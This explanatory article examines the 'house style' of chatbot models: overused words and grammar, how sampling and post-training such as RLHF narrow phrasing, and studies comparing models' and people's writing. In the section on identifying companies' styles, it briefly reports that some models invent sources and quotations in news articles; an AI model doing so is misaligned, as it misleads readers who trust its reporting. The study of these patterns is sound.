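# The house style of language models: whether it is a problem, and how models could vary their phrasing

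## What is a model's house style, and why might it matter?

Large language models are the programs that produce the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Each model uses some words, constructions and rhythms more often than human writers do, regardless of the user or subject. Together, these patterns are the model's house style. A single one, such as a particular verb or a stock paragraph ending, is a tic. Some researchers in linguistics, psychology and computer science worry that when many people read and write with the help of a few models, one house style could narrow the language those people absorb and pass on.

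The style is easiest to see beside plain prose. Here are two invented notices about the same change at a town library.

> The new Sunday hours aren't just a change to the schedule — they're a testament to the power of community. By fostering connection, curiosity, and lifelong learning, the library continues to play a vital role in our ever-evolving world. Because when doors open, so do possibilities.

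> From March the library will open on Sundays, noon to five. Most of the people who asked for Sunday hours work on Saturdays. To pay for them, the council is closing the building on Monday mornings, when hardly anyone comes.

The chatbot version begins by denying something nobody had claimed, then makes a grander claim instead. It groups its abstract nouns in threes, ends with a slogan, and uses words that readers have come to associate with chatbots, such as "testament", "fostering", "vital" and "ever-evolving". Its only fact is the Sunday hours, so it would work equally well with "museum" in place of "library". A house style depends on how often such habits appear, and no single habit proves that a machine was involved, since human copywriters wrote like this long before 2022.

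Real output reads the same way. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), a large study of sameness in model output, reports that DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, two models from different companies, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked for a short description of a range of iPhone cases. Chatty replies also follow formulas. *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak*, a 2026 essay by the security writer Bruce Schneier and Ada Palmer on Schneier on Security, describes a reply to "I hate Beth!" that validates the feeling ("That's completely valid"), offers to listen, and then asks a question. The reply is longer than a friend could say in person without being interrupted.

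### How a model produces text

A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. This random draw, called sampling, is why the same question can get different answers.

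The main setting that users and developers can adjust is temperature, a number *T* that divides every logit before the conversion:

probability of a token = exp(logit / *T*) ÷ the sum of exp(logit / *T*) over all tokens

Suppose the text so far is "Time is a", and only three words can come next: "river" with a logit of 2, "thief" with 1 and "weaver" with 0.

| Temperature | river | thief | weaver | Chance that two separate answers use the same word |
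|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 77% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 51% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 39% |

A low temperature exaggerates the differences between the scores, and a high one reduces them. Temperature never changes their order, so "river" remains the most likely word. A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, most of them wrong at any given point. Raising the temperature makes these wrong tokens more likely, until the text stops making sense.

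Developers often add a cut-off to guard against such nonsense. Under the common method called top-p, the software keeps the most likely tokens, just enough of them to reach a set share of the probability, and discards the rest. At a temperature of 1, "river" and "thief" together make up 91% of the probability, so a 90% cut-off also removes perfectly good words such as "weaver".

### Where the probabilities come from

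Training shapes the logits, and it happens in stages. Developers first train a base model only to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. With each prediction, training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that came next would have scored a little higher. A base model continues documents, so when given a question, it may well produce more questions, since questions often come in lists. Its style matches the text it is continuing, whether that is a legal contract or a teenager's blog.

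Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The examples show both what an answer should do and how it should sound, and a fairly small group of people or an earlier model may have written them all.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Training needs millions of judged answers, too many for people to judge, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's choices and score any answer. The assistant produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the human raters tend to prefer particular wording, such as familiar phrasing (a preference called typicality bias), the reward model can pass that preference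 on to every answer the assistant gives.

It is not settled which stage of training contributes most to a model's house style. In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, an opinion article drawing on work from several fields, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue that the statistical patterns of the original training text remain the main influence on a model's behaviour even after SFT and RLHF. They also cite evidence that reinforcement learning reduces stylistic variety. Both claims can be true if the base model supplies the common patterns and later training narrows the choice among them.

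### Four kinds of sameness

People who complain that chatbots all sound the same may mean any of four things. The simplest is repetition within one text, as when an essay uses "not just this but that" in four out of five paragraphs. Any reader can notice this, and an editor can remove it.

Similarity between one model's answers to the same request is harder to notice, because someone who asks once sees only one answer. To measure it, Jiang and colleagues drew 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. They compared the answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that are closer together for texts with similar content. Identical texts have a similarity score of 1, and answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. For 79% of the pairs of model and request, the 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8.

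Different models can also give similar answers, which limits the variety a user gains by switching chatbots or consulting several. Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between one model's answers and another's. Sometimes the answers were identical, as when two of the Qwen models, asked for a motto for a self-help page, both produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

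The worry is ultimately that people who use the models will write more alike. A fall in the variation between texts or between writers is called homogenisation. Similar output from models does not necessarily homogenise writers, since a million users might receive nearly the same draft and each rewrite it beyond recognition. Conversely, a model with quite varied output will still make its users' writing more alike if that output varies less than their writing did before. Measuring models alone therefore can't show whether their users' writing is becoming more alike, yet much of the alarm in this area is based on such measurements.

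### Wording and ideas

The difference between sameness of wording and sameness of ideas applies to all four. "Time is a river that carries us all" and "the years flow past like water" share an idea but hardly any words. Conversely, a hundred different opinions could all be written in the voice of the library notice.

Embedding scores blur the difference between shared style and shared ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity of pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. Half of the pairs scored above about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Two different ideas can therefore often look alike just because they answer the same request in the same house style. This doesn't explain all of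 the similarity that Jiang and colleagues found, since their same-request pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often. We don't know how much of the rest is unusual, because neither study measured how similar people's answers to the same requests would be.

Counting the ideas directly gives a cleaner result. Schaeffer and colleagues gathered 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had another model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, and the next most common comparison, a sculptor, appeared in 18.4% (some answers offered several metaphors). Rewording would not reduce this concentration of ideas, because the rivers would just become streams and currents. However, time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

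### The argument for concern

The case that a house style is a problem for society, and not merely an irritation, has five steps.

1. Models write in a distinctive style.
2. Very many people meet that style.
3. People absorb the language that they meet.
4. The result is less variety in how people write and speak.
5. The loss of that variety matters more than what people gain from the models.

Any step can be wrong even if the others are right. Someone who thinks each step is 80% likely to be right, if the earlier ones are, should give the whole argument only about a 33% chance.

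The differences between models' styles might be more superficial than they look. If style varied a lot between companies' models, or changed with each release, people would have no single style to converge on.

There is less doubt about how many people use chatbots. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas* (Rocha, 2026) in the Portuguese newspaper Observador. A month later Google's parent company said that its Gemini app had reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The two figures shouldn't be added together, since many people use both. The ChatGPT figure may also count some people more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) cites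 a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI researchers and others, which says that a person who has several accounts, or who visits from several devices without logging in, can appear as several users. Even after a large correction, the total would still be in the hundreds of millions. These totals don't measure how much model prose each person reads. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula once a week reads very little of it, and people who never open a chatbot may still read it daily in emails and product descriptions.

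The best-known evidence that people may absorb a model's house style is the rise of "delve" in speech since ChatGPT appeared. The Schneier on Security essay compares this to a child picking up speech patterns from a new companion, and cites a 2022 study in which children from homes with voice assistants became curt with people too. Both comparisons are suggestive, but they concern children and speech, and most chatbot users are adults reading a screen. A commenter called Babelon objected to the essay's long chain of assumptions and its repeated use of "will", and suggested that people might react by inventing ways of talking that models can't follow, as teenagers do with their parents.

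Writers who absorb new language can each gain variety while the group loses it. Suppose ten writers each use a different word for "important", and all ten then start using "crucial" half of the time. Each writer now uses two words instead of one, but the chance that two of them choose the same word on a given occasion has risen from zero to one in four. The group's loss of variety is therefore hard for the writers themselves to notice, and a study of individual vocabularies could miss it altogether.

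Sourati and colleagues give several reasons to value variety in how people write and reason. Variation in language carries information about the writer, and some of it is medically useful. Dropped function words, repetition and misspelling can be early signs of Alzheimer's disease, and a model that polishes a text removes them. Groups whose members reason differently can outperform groups made up of the most able individuals. Sourati and colleagues also grant that uniformity has benefits. It makes coordination easier, a standard language can reduce bias against people who speak a nonstandard dialect, and prose with fewer personal traces makes its writer harder to profile.

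They appeal to John Stuart Mill, who held that people approach the whole truth of a subject only by hearing "persons of every variety of opinion". But Mill was writing about opinions, and two people can disagree completely in the same flat prose. A society could therefore lose much of its variety of phrasing and keep its variety of opinion. Sourati and colleagues regard language and thought as intertwined, so that a loss of variety in one threatens the other. If they are right, the tics in the library notice are an early sign of a serious problem. If the link is weak, the language only becomes less colourful, which some people will mind a great deal and others hardly at all.

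## How distinctive is the style, and do different models share it?

The argument for concern depends on models having a distinctive style and on models from different companies sharing much of it. Counts of words and grammatical constructions are good evidence that the style is distinctive. The evidence on whether companies' models share it seems contradictory at first. The best detectors can nearly always identify whether a text came from an Anthropic, Google or OpenAI model, yet models from different companies give very similar answers to the same request.

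### Counting a tic

The simplest measure of a tic is a ratio. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, divide a pattern's rate in model text by its rate in human text:

ratio = uses per million words of model text ÷ uses per million words of human text

In *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, Massaro (2026) counted the phrase "one of the most", for example, in two collections of about eight million words each, one written by various models and the other by people. The models used it 2,787 times (348 per million words) and the people 870 times (109 per million), so the models used it 3.2 times as often.

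Paech and colleagues had each model they studied write 2,000 stories from prompts posted on Reddit, and some words and phrases appeared far more often than in human writing. The small Google model gemma-3-12b used the name "Elara" at 85,513 times the human rate. The ratio was 1,192 for "heart hammered ribs" and 731 for "voice trembling slightly". (The software drops common short words before it counts phrases, so "heart hammered ribs" comes from sentences like "her heart hammered against her ribs".) "It's not X, it's Y", probably the best-known tic, had a much smaller ratio, at most 6.3.

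Huge ratios mostly reflect how rare the pattern is in human text. If people write "Elara" once in every 100 million words, a model with a ratio of 85,513 writes it once in about 1,170 words. If people write "It's not X, it's Y" once in every 5,000 words, a model that uses it 6.3 times as often writes it once in about 800 words. A reader would see the second pattern more often, although its ratio is more than 10,000 times smaller.

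The ratios also depend on which human text the models are compared with. For phrases, Paech and colleagues compared the models' stories with fiction from Reddit and older books from Project Gutenberg. For single words, they used wordfreq, a general list of English word frequencies. Fiction uses words for muttering and grinning more often than general English does, so some words probably have high ratios more because the text is fiction than because a model wrote it. "Stammered", at 2,043 times the human rate, may be one of them. The phrase ratios are more reliable because they compare stories with stories.

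Ranking a model's patterns by their ratios gives its slop fingerprint. Paech and colleagues' version lists the 120 most overused words, along with the top 40 two-word phrases and the top 40 three-word phrases. A pattern has to appear in answers to at least three different prompts, so that a character's name from one long story doesn't get onto the list. Some models repeat a phrase far more often than that. One version of Mistral Small wrote "eyes never leaving" 102 times in its answers to 96 prompts. A fingerprint taken from fiction won't apply to business emails, because phrases like this rarely appear in them.

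### Grammar and rhetoric

Habits of grammar are harder to spot and remove than a word like "tapestry", which anyone can search for and delete. In *Do LLMs Write Like Humans?* (2025), Reinhart and colleagues gave six models 500-word passages by human writers, had them write the next 500 words, and counted 66 grammatical and rhetorical features in the results. According to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), models trained as assistants used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people did. These are "-ing" phrases like the one that ends "the council extended its hours, reflecting a commitment to families". The models also used 1.5 to 2 times as many nominalizations, which are nouns made from other words, such as "flexibility" from "flexible".

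The same two habits appear in statistics reports, a very different kind of writing. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) compares model-written reports with reports by experts and with student reports from before chatbots were common. The models used longer words and more present participles and nominalizations than either group. Experts stood out for using the passive with no stated agent ("findings are limited by the small sample size").

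Models also shift other people's writing toward a similar style when they edit it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai et al., 2026) found that three models editing people's drafts cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and increased adjectives by 57% to 90%. People revising a draft typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that when a model rewrites scientific prose, it adds commas, removes brackets and uses more words like "enhance" and "highlight".

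*Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) found fewer participial clauses in model text than in human text, contrary to other studies. It counted 1,116 in 25,000 model sentences and 1,736 in the same number of human sentences. The models used more relative clauses than the human writers, 6,721 against 4,929, while the human writers used more of the rarer constructions. The studies may have counted different kinds of participle, since this paper's example, "having tried that", usually opens a sentence, whereas the typical chatbot participle comes at the end. News writing may also differ from other genres, so a list of grammatical markers from one genre is an unreliable guide to another.

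Recent models also have habits that would look out of place in the library notice. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) searched chats, coding sessions and essays from nine recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for features that psychologists have linked to slow or difficult reading. All nine models went beyond the human comparison texts in two ways. They gave lifeless subjects verbs that normally need a living one ("this asymmetry bites"), and they used word pairs that never occurred in the comparison texts. In chats, most models also strung nouns together, as in "horror movie soundtrack generator", and left out the optional "that" in phrases like "the house that the builders finished".

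Clark and colleagues compared the models' chat responses with film subtitles, which are a poor match for a conversation with a chatbot, so they added a second test. They used software to translate each model sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but changes the wording. If a feature becomes less common after translation, the model could have said the same thing more plainly. Rare word pairs, inanimate subjects and several other features became less common for almost all the recent models. Translation tends to make any text less distinctive, but that can't fully explain the result, because text from the 2024 Llama 3.1 models changed very little.

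So people now call two rather different styles AI writing. The library notice uses too many words for its one fact, while the sentences that Clark and colleagues describe are too compressed for a reader to follow comfortably.

### Repeated phrases

A text can avoid every notorious word and still repeat itself. Massaro measured this repetition by calculating what share of the two-, three- and four-word runs in a text were distinct. A text that never repeats a four-word run scores 100% for four-word runs.

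Massaro compared two autobiographical texts of about the same length. ChatGPT generated the first, *The Inner Life of an AI* (2022), and a human editor, Forrest Xiao, wrote the prompts and assembled the book. The second was an excerpt from *The Education of Henry Adams*, the memoir of an American historian. Massaro also compared the two eight-million-word collections.

| Text | Two-word runs | Three-word runs | Four-word runs |
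|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's memoir | 36% | 61% | 76% |
| Henry Adams | 66% | 93% | 99% |
| Large collection, models | 16% | 47% | 69% |
| Large collection, people | 26% | 66% | 89% |

The memoirs can't be compared with the large collections, because longer texts always repeat more. Adams rarely repeats a four-word sequence. ChatGPT's memoir contains "as an AI" 110 times, nearly always at the start of a sentence, while the most common three-word sequence in the Adams excerpt, "he could not", occurs 22 times.

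The memoir comparison is weak evidence, because Adams was an admired stylist and the ChatGPT of 2022 is obsolete. A book assembled from many separate chatbot answers will also repeat phrases such as "as an AI", because each answer starts afresh. The large collections are more informative, and they support the same conclusion. In eight million words of text, people used 122,758 different ones and the models used 46,260. Some of that gap may arise because the text contains misspellings, or because far more people than models wrote it. Massaro repeated the analysis without the sequences that occur only once, which should remove most of the misspellings, and the models' text still relied more heavily on its most common phrases.

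Massaro also argues that a writer with fewer phrases must express fewer ideas. He assumes that different sequences of words make different claims, which he calls a coarse assumption. It is false for paraphrases. For example, "the shop shuts at five" and "closing time is 5 p.m." share no words but mean the same thing. So although the counts are good evidence of repetitive phrasing, they are much weaker evidence of a narrow range of ideas.

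### Telling the models apart

The 67 models whose fingerprints Paech and colleagues compared overuse many of the same words and phrases. "Flickered" is among the 120 most overused words for 66 of them, and "voice barely above a whisper", or a close variant, is among the most overused three-word phrases for 46. But the full rankings are much more similar within a model family than between families. Paech and colleagues concluded that removing a model's tics requires a list made for that model.

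Linguists call the habits that distinguish one person's language from another's an idiolect. In Scientific American's *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style*, the linguist Karolina Rudnicka applies the term to chatbots. She compared short texts about diabetes by ChatGPT and Gemini using Burrows's Delta, a standard authorship test based on how often texts use common words. A lower score means two texts are more alike. A random tenth of ChatGPT's texts scored 0.92 against all of ChatGPT's texts and 1.49 against Gemini's. A tenth of Gemini's scored 0.84 against Gemini's and 1.45 against ChatGPT's. Each sample was part of the set it matched, which makes the match look somewhat closer than it is, but the difference in vocabulary is plain. ChatGPT preferred "glucose" and Gemini preferred "sugar", with "high blood sugar" appearing 158 times in Gemini's texts and 25 times in ChatGPT's.

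Classifiers, programs that sort texts by source, can easily distinguish different chatbots' writing. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports one that was right 97.1% of the time when identifying which of five chatbots had written an answer, compared with 20% for guessing. Four sizes of the same model, Qwen-2.5, were much harder to tell apart, and the classifier was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

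Model stories can be recognised by their plots as well as their wording, so they would still be recognisable if an editor removed every verbal tic. *StoryScope* (Russell et al., 2026) ignored style and described 61,608 stories by features of their plots, such as whether events ran in order. Those features alone separated human from model stories with a score of 93.2%, where 100% is perfect. When the task was to identify which of six sources a story came from, the score was 68.4%. Model stories stated their themes more openly and tied up causes more neatly.

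In the most recent test (*Frontier models need only one text*, 2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They then asked a leading model, rather than a trained classifier, what had written each text, with no list of candidates and no web access.

| Model making the guess | Right company, for texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models | Right company, for texts by the other eight companies' models |
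|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% |

The top three guessers also had to explain their answers, and they described each company's style in much the same way. They associated GPT models with hedged claims, aphorisms and no comma before the last "and" in a list; Claude models with charitable treatment of opposing views, dry wit and quiet endings; and Gemini models with strings of adjectives, clichés, and invented sources and quotations in news articles. The agreement between guessers from rival companies suggests that the traits are real, although a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

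Even the best guesser, Fable 5.2, could seldom name the exact model. It did so for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, and usually named an older model from the same company. Each company's style seems to persist from one release to the next, at least enough for a good guesser to recognise it.

The low scores for the other eight companies have two possible explanations. A guesser may not have information about a new model and so default to a famous name, or the new model may really write like the famous one. Desai and colleagues think the first explanation accounts for most of the mistakes. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is an exception. The top three guessers attributed nearly all of its texts to Claude and described the same dry wit in them as in Claude's own. Fable 5.2 had correctly attributed 93% of the texts by an earlier version, Kimi K2.5, to Moonshot.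 The change fits Anthropic's public allegation that Moonshot had trained models on Claude's output, a practice called distillation. Distillation can spread one company's style to other companies' models, so people who have never used Claude may still read similar prose.

A classifier can name the company behind a text with high accuracy even when the companies' models have similar styles. Suppose one model starts 20% of its sentences with a conjunction and another starts 30% that way. A reader wouldn't notice the difference in a paragraph. Over 300 sentences, the expected counts are 60 and 90, and a program that counted them would identify the right model about 98% of the time. Classifiers combine hundreds of such differences, so they can succeed on much shorter texts. The differences only need to be consistent, so a classifier can tell two models apart even if both differ far more from human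 writers than from each other.

The difference from human writers is large enough to detect. When Desai and colleagues asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text, Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the texts that were entirely AI-written and wrongly flagged one human writer out of 9,687. It did worse with text that a model had only edited, some of which had very few words changed.

### How the style changes between releases

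A company's style may stay recognisable from release to release and still change a lot. *Beyond "AI Language"* (Rudnicka and Juzek, 2026) compared essays by six models, nearly all released in 2024, with essays that six models current in early 2026 wrote from the same prompts. Rudnicka and Juzek then counted the 150 most common words in the essays on health misinformation and used principal component analysis to find the direction in which the texts differed most.

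That direction corresponded to the models' age. All six older models fell on one side and five of the six newer ones on the other, although the method had no information about dates. The exception, Mistral Nemo, came out in mid-2024. Words such as "individuals", "informed", "significant" and "promoting" were more typical of the older texts, which read like a cautious official leaflet. The newer texts favored "because", "truth", "real" and "but", and sounded more like someone making a case. As a check, Rudnicka and Juzek ran one older model twice more, and both runs landed close to its original position.

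This is evidence that different companies' models share a style and that the style changes. The models moved in the same direction over about two years, and the 2024 style now sounds out of date.

Models still differ widely despite the common movement. Claude Haiku 4.5 used 30,612 contractions per million words, or about one word in 33. GPT-5.4 Mini, from the same period, used 1,236, or about one word in 800. The older Claude Haiku had used 2,550, so the rate rose twelvefold between the two Haiku models. OpenAI's models hardly changed over the same period, as GPT-4o had used 1,085. A description of AI's use of contractions based on one company's models would have been badly wrong about another's.

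Companies can also reduce a habit from one release to the next. Clark and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 used fewer of the hard-to-read features than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons. In eight of these, the gap was clearly larger than chance would explain.

Rudnicka and Juzek also compared the models with people, using Reddit posts and Reuters articles. Human writers differed from one another more than the models did, and a single writer varied more from text to text than a single model did. The comparison is rough because the human texts were about other subjects. If the result holds up, a reader who switches between chatbots gets some variety, but less than one who switches between human authors.

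### Similar answers from different models

The Artificial Hivemind study seems to offer the strongest evidence of convergence. Jiang and colleagues found high similarity scores both within one model and between models. They also pooled 25 models' answers to each request and picked out the 50 most similar, which came from about eight different models on average.

Eight is hard to interpret on its own. If every model had its own way of answering, the 50 most similar answers would all come from one model. If the choice of model made no difference, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that they would come from about 22. Eight is closer to one than to 22, so the models have a good deal in common but remain partly distinct.

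The similarity scores also need a baseline. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests, but that baseline is too easy to exceed, so Schaeffer and colleagues used different ideas given in answer to the same request. They sorted the ideas once by having a model label them and once by looking for clusters in the embeddings.

| Pairs of answers | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Same request, any ideas (Jiang and colleagues) | 81% | 61% |
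| Same request, different ideas, sorted by clusters | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, different ideas, sorted by labels | 54% | 20% |

The top row comes from a run with a sampling rule meant to increase variety, though whether such rules or better prompts can restore variety is disputed. The fairer comparison still shows a two- to threefold difference (61% versus 32% and 20%).

Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed the study's best-known chart, which plotted the models' metaphors about time as points in two dimensions. Jiang and colleagues wrote that the points formed "just two primary clusters", one of rivers and one of weavers. But the embeddings behind the chart have far more than two dimensions, and in Schaeffer and colleagues' replication a two-dimensional chart kept only 25% to 41% of the variation. When they relabelled answers from 43 of the original study's models, they found a river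 in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, and the answers were, if anything, more concentrated than it implied.

The current version of the Hivemind paper is more cautious than the original. Jiang and colleagues now describe "two visually prominent regions" rather than two primary clusters, and they acknowledge that their comparison is "not a matched baseline". The measurements still stand, but the changes weaken the claim that they reveal a collapse.

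A text's subject, ideas and wording all affect its embedding, so style may account for only part of this similarity. In Schaeffer and colleagues' figures, two answers to different requests scored 0.109 when different models wrote them and 0.111 when the same model did. If a shared house style had much effect on the score, answers from the same model should have been noticeably more alike. Two answers to the same request with different ideas had a median score of 0.70 to 0.72. Sharing a request therefore raised the score by about 0.6, compared with 0.002 for sharing a model. Style may matter more when the subject is the same, but these figures can't show whether it does.

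That mostly explains how models can give similar answers and still be identifiable. The classifier with 97.1% accuracy also used embeddings, but it was trained to pick out the features that separate one chatbot from another. An untrained similarity score mostly reflects the subject. Two models' answers can score as near-duplicates because both compare time to a river, even if one model consistently writes "glucose" where the other writes "sugar".

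None of these scores shows whether people would have done better. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so people asked for a metaphor for time might often choose a river too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but they suspected that most of the paid participants had used a chatbot, so they didn't use the answers as a baseline.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, compared models with people on tests of creative thinking. Answers from a group of different models varied much less than answers from a group of people, even after allowing for similarities between related models and for differences in how models and people format an answer. This is the best evidence that the sameness is more than an effect of asking everyone the same question. But Wenger and Kenett measured the meaning of the answers, so their result doesn't show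 whether the models phrased their ideas alike.

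## Why does training give a model favourite phrases?

A model's favourite phrases could come from the tastes of the people who rate its answers, from side effects of the rewards used in training, from the example answers it imitates, or from the chat format itself. All of these can operate at once. Most of the evidence comes from comparing one model before and after some stage of training, which rarely isolates a cause because so much changes in between. A few studies changed only one factor, so their results deserve more weight, though most of them used small models and measured ideas or opinions rather than wording.

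### A taste for the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper better known for the prompting method in its title, give the most precise account of how RLHF could narrow a model's choices. They start from typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what they have met before, and to judge text that is easy to read as truer and better. Zhang and colleagues build this preference into the reward for an answer:

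reward = true quality + α × log(base probability)

The base probability is the probability that the base model gives the answer. It measures how typical the answer is, because the base model learned from an enormous amount of text. The number α is the strength of the bias. When α is above zero, the more typical of two equally good answers gets the higher reward.

RLHF does not simply maximise the reward, because a model that did so could drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, so training maximises:

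average reward − β × distance from the base model

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and β sets how heavily it counts. This problem has an exact solution, in which the sign ∝ means "proportional to":

trained probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

The last step is to put the biased reward into this solution. The exponential of (α ÷ β) × log(base probability) is just the base probability raised to the power α ÷ β. Multiplying it by the base probability already in the formula gives:

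trained probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × exp(true quality ÷ β), where γ = 1 + α ÷ β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, and a power greater than 1 exaggerates differences. Suppose three answers are equally good and α is twice β, so γ is 3. The quality term is the same for all three and cancels out, so the trained shares are the cubes of the base shares, rescaled to add up to 100%.

| Answer | Base share | Cube of the base share | Trained share |
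|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0.125 | 78% |
| Second | 30% | 0.027 | 17% |
| Third | 20% | 0.008 | 5% |

Two separate answers would match 38% of the time under the base model and 64% of the time after training. The effect is like dividing the temperature by three, but it applies to whole answers instead of single tokens and is built into the model. This can happen even if no rater dislikes the third answer. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) start from the same solution in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* and point out that when the penalty is weak, even a small gap in reward becomes a strong preference.

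To test for this bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which each answer is rated for both correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with the same correctness rating, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rated more helpful than an answer one standard deviation less typical. In four further datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one about 54% to 62% of the time, though the judge in one of them was GPT-4 rather than a person.

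This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but it is correlational. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, so if typical text is also clearer, α partly measures quality rather than bias.

The size of the effect is even less certain. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, an α of 0.57 on the first scale is only 0.0057 on the second. With β at 0.1, γ would be about 1.06, far below 3. Typicality bias could still decide many close choices, but the test doesn't establish a collapse like the one in the table.

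### Tics that are rare in human text

Sharpening can only exaggerate preferences that the base model already has. If the base model gives three answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, cubing these and rescaling them to sum to 100% reduces the third to 0.4%. Yet many tics are rare in human text, and a process that favours typical wording should make them rarer.

Part of the explanation is that a word can be rare overall and still be the most likely choice in its context. Hardly anyone is named Elara, but a base model may rank the name first for the heroine of a certain kind of story, and sharpening would then make it the usual choice. Zhang and colleagues print three stories that a model wrote from the opening "Without a goodbye", and all three continue with "Elara vanished. Her side of the bed was cold".

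Context explains less about scientific vocabulary. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts to two versions of a small Llama model, one before post-training and one after, and counted the words in their continuations. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words before post-training to 51.4 after, and the verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. Both versions had the same task, and the base model almost never used "nuanced", so sharpening alone could hardly have produced the increase.

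Juzek and Ward found 814 words that the post-trained version used significantly more often than the base version, and it used 813 of them more often than the human writers of the abstracts had. Post-training therefore seems to have introduced much of this model's house style. We can't tell from this comparison which part of post-training was responsible, because the two versions differ in both SFT and preference training. Juzek and Ward suspected preference training, on the grounds that nobody had linked SFT to overused words.

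### Who rated the answers?

If raters like particular words, a reward model could learn to reward those words directly, however rare they are. This is a popular explanation for why models use "delve" so often. AI companies often hire raters in African countries, and some commentators have suggested that the word is more common in the English people speak there, particularly in Nigeria.

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, looked for support in the International Corpus of English, which has separate collections for different national varieties. They found no variety in which "delve" and 20 other typical ChatGPT words were especially common. This is evidence against a very large difference between varieties, but the test is weak because most of the collections contain only about a million words. "Delve" appeared 0.58 times per million words in biomedical abstracts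 from 2020. At that rate, a collection might contain one example or none, even if speakers of that variety used the word twice as often as other people.

In their 2025 study, Juzek and Ward tested raters' tastes directly. They recruited 400 people, 90% from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, and showed them pairs of abstracts that Llama had written from the same notes. One abstract in each pair contained more of the words whose use had increased between the two Llama versions. The researchers left out "delve" and other notorious words because participants might have recognised them as signs of a chatbot. About half of the ratings passed the checks for attention and speed, and in those, participants chose the abstract with more of the tested words 52.4% of the time.

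Even such a slight preference could have a large effect. If a reward model learned it exactly, the gap in reward would be about 0.1 (the logarithm of 52.4 ÷ 47.6). With β at 0.1, RLHF would turn an even split between the two kinds of abstract into a split of 72% to 28%. With β at 0.02, the split would be 99% to 1%.

The experiment shows that these raters preferred one set of texts, but not that such preferences caused Llama's habits. The result for "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, fits that explanation badly. When the wordier abstract contained the word, participants chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time. They may already have learned to distrust "nuanced", as participants in India seemed to distrust "delve" in the 2024 study when an abstract opened with it.

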